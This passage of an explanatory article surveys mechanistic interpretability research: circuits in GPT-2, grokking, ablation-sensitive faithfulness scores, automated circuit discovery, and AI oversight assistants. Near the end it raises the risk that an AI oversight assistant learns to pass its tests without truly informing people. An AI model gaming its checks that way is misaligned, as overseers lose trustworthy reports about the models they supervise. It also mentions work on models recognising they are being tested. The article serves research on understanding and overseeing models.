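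Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that mislead the model. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

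The circuit explains only the role of attention heads, although disabling the neurons in all layers after the first makes the model unable to do the task.

### A fuller account of a smaller network

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which explains almost everything a network does. The network has only one layer and was trained only to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

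The network treats numbers as angles on a circle, where adding means rotating. Its score for each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* is approximately

Σ *αₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The cosines all equal 1 at the right answer and largely cancel out at other answers. If every weight *αₖ* is 1, the cosines for inputs 100 and 50 add up to 5 at the right answer, *c* = 37, but to about −2 at *c* = 38.

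This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing all other frequencies from the output reduced the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten directions through which the neurons pass these cosines and the matching sines to the output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27. That is worse than the loss from giving every answer the same probability, which is ln 113 ≈ 4.73.

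The circuit helped explain *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly succeeds on new ones. The researchers measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found that the circuit had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400 over the data. The jump came after roughly 10,000 passes, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

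According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. That account predicted two further kinds of training behaviour, which experiments confirmed. This is the best evidence that researchers can learn something from a circuit that they would miss by studying outputs alone. But *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers can learn either of two algorithms for modular addition, "Clock" or "Pizza", so even a complete description of one network's circuit may be wrong for another network.

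### What each approach costs and covers

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would require automation. Transluce bases its programme on this need for automation. Its founders argue that people struggle to understand AI systems because a model's activations are megabytes of arbitrary numbers, its possible behaviours multiply with every possible prompt, and its training data are on the scale of the internet. They want AI agents to explore the models, so that more computing power yields more understanding.

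Automated description covers far more of a model than a hand-built circuit does. The indirect-object circuit explains part of what 26 heads do for one kind of sentence, while Transluce described every neuron of a much larger model for about $21,000. Researchers may also need to find a new circuit for each new model. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, they again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

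Developers release new models much faster than researchers can repeat such an analysis by hand. In *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, Steinhardt argues that relying on general AI progress to improve automated tools would be too slow, since general chatbots will not be superhuman at overseeing AI until AI itself is superhuman. He therefore wants specialised assistants that improve with data and computing power, partly independently of that progress.

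Steinhardt's argument depends on many oversight tasks being hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it is hard to find which components cause a behaviour, but an experiment can test a proposed answer. Such checks can supply an automatic reward for training. His main evidence is Transluce's small explainer, which outscored a larger general-purpose model. However, the explainer was trained on a larger model's descriptions, so it was only partly independent of general progress.

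An advantage of circuits is that they commit researchers to predictions that can fail. Wang and colleagues predicted that their circuit and the full model would behave similarly whichever of the circuit's heads were removed from both, then found sets of heads for which this was false. Neuron descriptions can score well and still be wrong, and activation decoders can invent answers, with no sign of the error in the wording. A circuit is a causal claim from the start. Descriptions can also be tested by experiment, but readers may accept a plausible one without asking for a test.

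### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A refutable prediction is less useful if the result depends on details of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit with other reasonable forms of *ablation*, which means replacing activations to remove their information. The original result was 87%. Some other methods gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favors the correct name by a wider margin than the full model does, or below 0%, which means it ranks the wrong name higher.

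Replacing connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score. This version best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed, yet its median score was well over 100%. Using activations from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

The score even depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences for two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual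 sentences.

They do not conclude that one form of ablation is correct. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that determine this. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information, so it tests only the choice between names.

In a tiny model built to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x", one connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Activations from another input carry the same positions, so using those instead means the connection can be left out. Which circuit is right depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

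These results cast more doubt on the 87% figure than on the account of individual heads, since Wang and colleagues tested the heads' main roles separately. But Miller and colleagues warn that a different method might have led to a different circuit.

### From automatic search to attribution graphs

Researchers have since automated much of the work. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, and his co-authors introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on each connection with one from an altered input, and drops the connection if the output barely changes. It recovered most of a circuit that people had found by hand.

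Such comparisons can be misleading when the hand-built circuit was defined with a different form of ablation from the one the algorithm uses. On the tiny models, ACDC and two other algorithms seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined that circuit with the same ablation as the algorithms and adapted two of them to test connections, all three recovered it perfectly. ACDC returns only a diagram, so a person still has to work out what each part does.

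In 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced a form of circuit tracing that replaces neurons with more interpretable features. They use a *transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from a few features in a large dictionary. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the next step. For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights and every other non-linear part of the model at the values they have for that prompt. Each feature's influence on later features then simply adds up, and the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

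*A* = *aₛ wₛₜ*,

where *aₛ* is the strength of feature *s* and *wₛₜ* is the weight of the connection. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1.5. Dropping the negligible contributions leaves an *attribution graph*.

The method doesn't require a separate experiment for every connection, but each graph applies only to the prompt it was built for. Because the attention weights are frozen, the method also can't explain why a head attends where it does. People still do much of the interpretation. In the vision-language study, experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

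These graphs have also led to falsifiable claims. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen studied whether language models plan rhymes. They required that a feature predict the rhyming word before the model produces it, and that changing the feature affect that word.

### Circuits with automatic descriptions

Transluce's pipeline ADAG combines the two approaches. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, including Steinhardt and Schwettmann, use it to trace circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and describe the results in words. It works directly on neurons because earlier work by the same four researchers had found that neuron circuits are about as compact as circuits made of autoencoder features. ADAG works as follows:

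1. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the leading output scores with respect to that activation, and keeps the neurons with a large enough result.
2. For each neuron, it records how much every input token contributed to the activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.
3. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects.
4. Language models describe each group's inputs and effects and score the descriptions by simulation, as in Transluce's neuron pipeline.

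The second step addresses a weakness of descriptions based on exemplars, which mark only the token where a neuron is active. Outside the first three layers, the eight tokens before that token were not enough to explain the activation.

For the third step, ADAG sets negative similarities to zero, then combines the similarity of inputs *x* and the similarity of effects *y* into 2*xy*/(*x* + *y*). Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions have a combined similarity of zero, so ADAG tends to put them in different groups.

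Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on a question that people had already analysed by hand: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? The model first retrieves Texas, then its capital. On eight hand-made groups of neurons, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and an expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of effects, the scores were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions because the pipeline kept the best of 20 attempts and, for effects, the same language model wrote and scored them.

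Interventions give better evidence. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Setting the neurons in a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group linked to capital cities made the model answer "Texas" instead. Removing most other groups had little effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain these changes.

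Published circuits are becoming less useful for testing tools that rely on language models, whose training data may describe them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main parts of the indirect-object circuit and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. A language model could likewise have helped label the Dallas circuit from memory, but memorization would not explain the effects of removing neurons.

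ADAG's second case is newer, and its results are mixed. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Suppressing one group of neurons, whose label refers to redirecting the user to safety, raised the rate to 88%, as expected. But suppressing another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", lowered the rate to 0%, the opposite of what its label suggests. A group can therefore influence the output and still have a misleading label, which researchers can discover by experiment because ADAG identifies the neurons behind each label.

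### Judging interpretability by its use

Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has moved away from full reverse engineering. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of it but thought partial understanding would still help. Identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could be enough if developers combined it with other safety techniques.

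In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team would work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, and would measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on today's models. The post's summary advocates "method minimalism", in which researchers start with prompting, probes, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complex only if these fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simply steering activations worked better than complex methods.

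This standard is hard for both circuits and descriptions to meet, because neither a high faithfulness score nor a high description score counts as success. It may also undervalue basic research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The grokking study partly fits this argument, since it explained a puzzle about training without solving a practical problem.

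In his reply, *Scalable end to end interpretability*, Steinhardt takes a position between full reverse engineering, which he considers indirect and perhaps impossible, and the pragmatic approach, which he thinks focuses too little on how networks build complex computations from simpler parts. He proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding neurons that switch a behaviour off. The assistants must also pass their knowledge through a form that people can inspect, such as the list of concepts in Transluce's concept decoders.

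This proposal would use the experiments that researchers run to test circuits as the training signal for automated description. An assistant might still learn to pass the tests without informing people. A reader of Steinhardt's essay on oversight assistants raised this problem for neuron descriptions. Steinhardt replied that some of this was probably happening, but that the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better when his team checked a few by hand. He suggests also rewarding assistants for how well people can predict a model's behaviour after reading their answers, using a language model in place of people where necessary.
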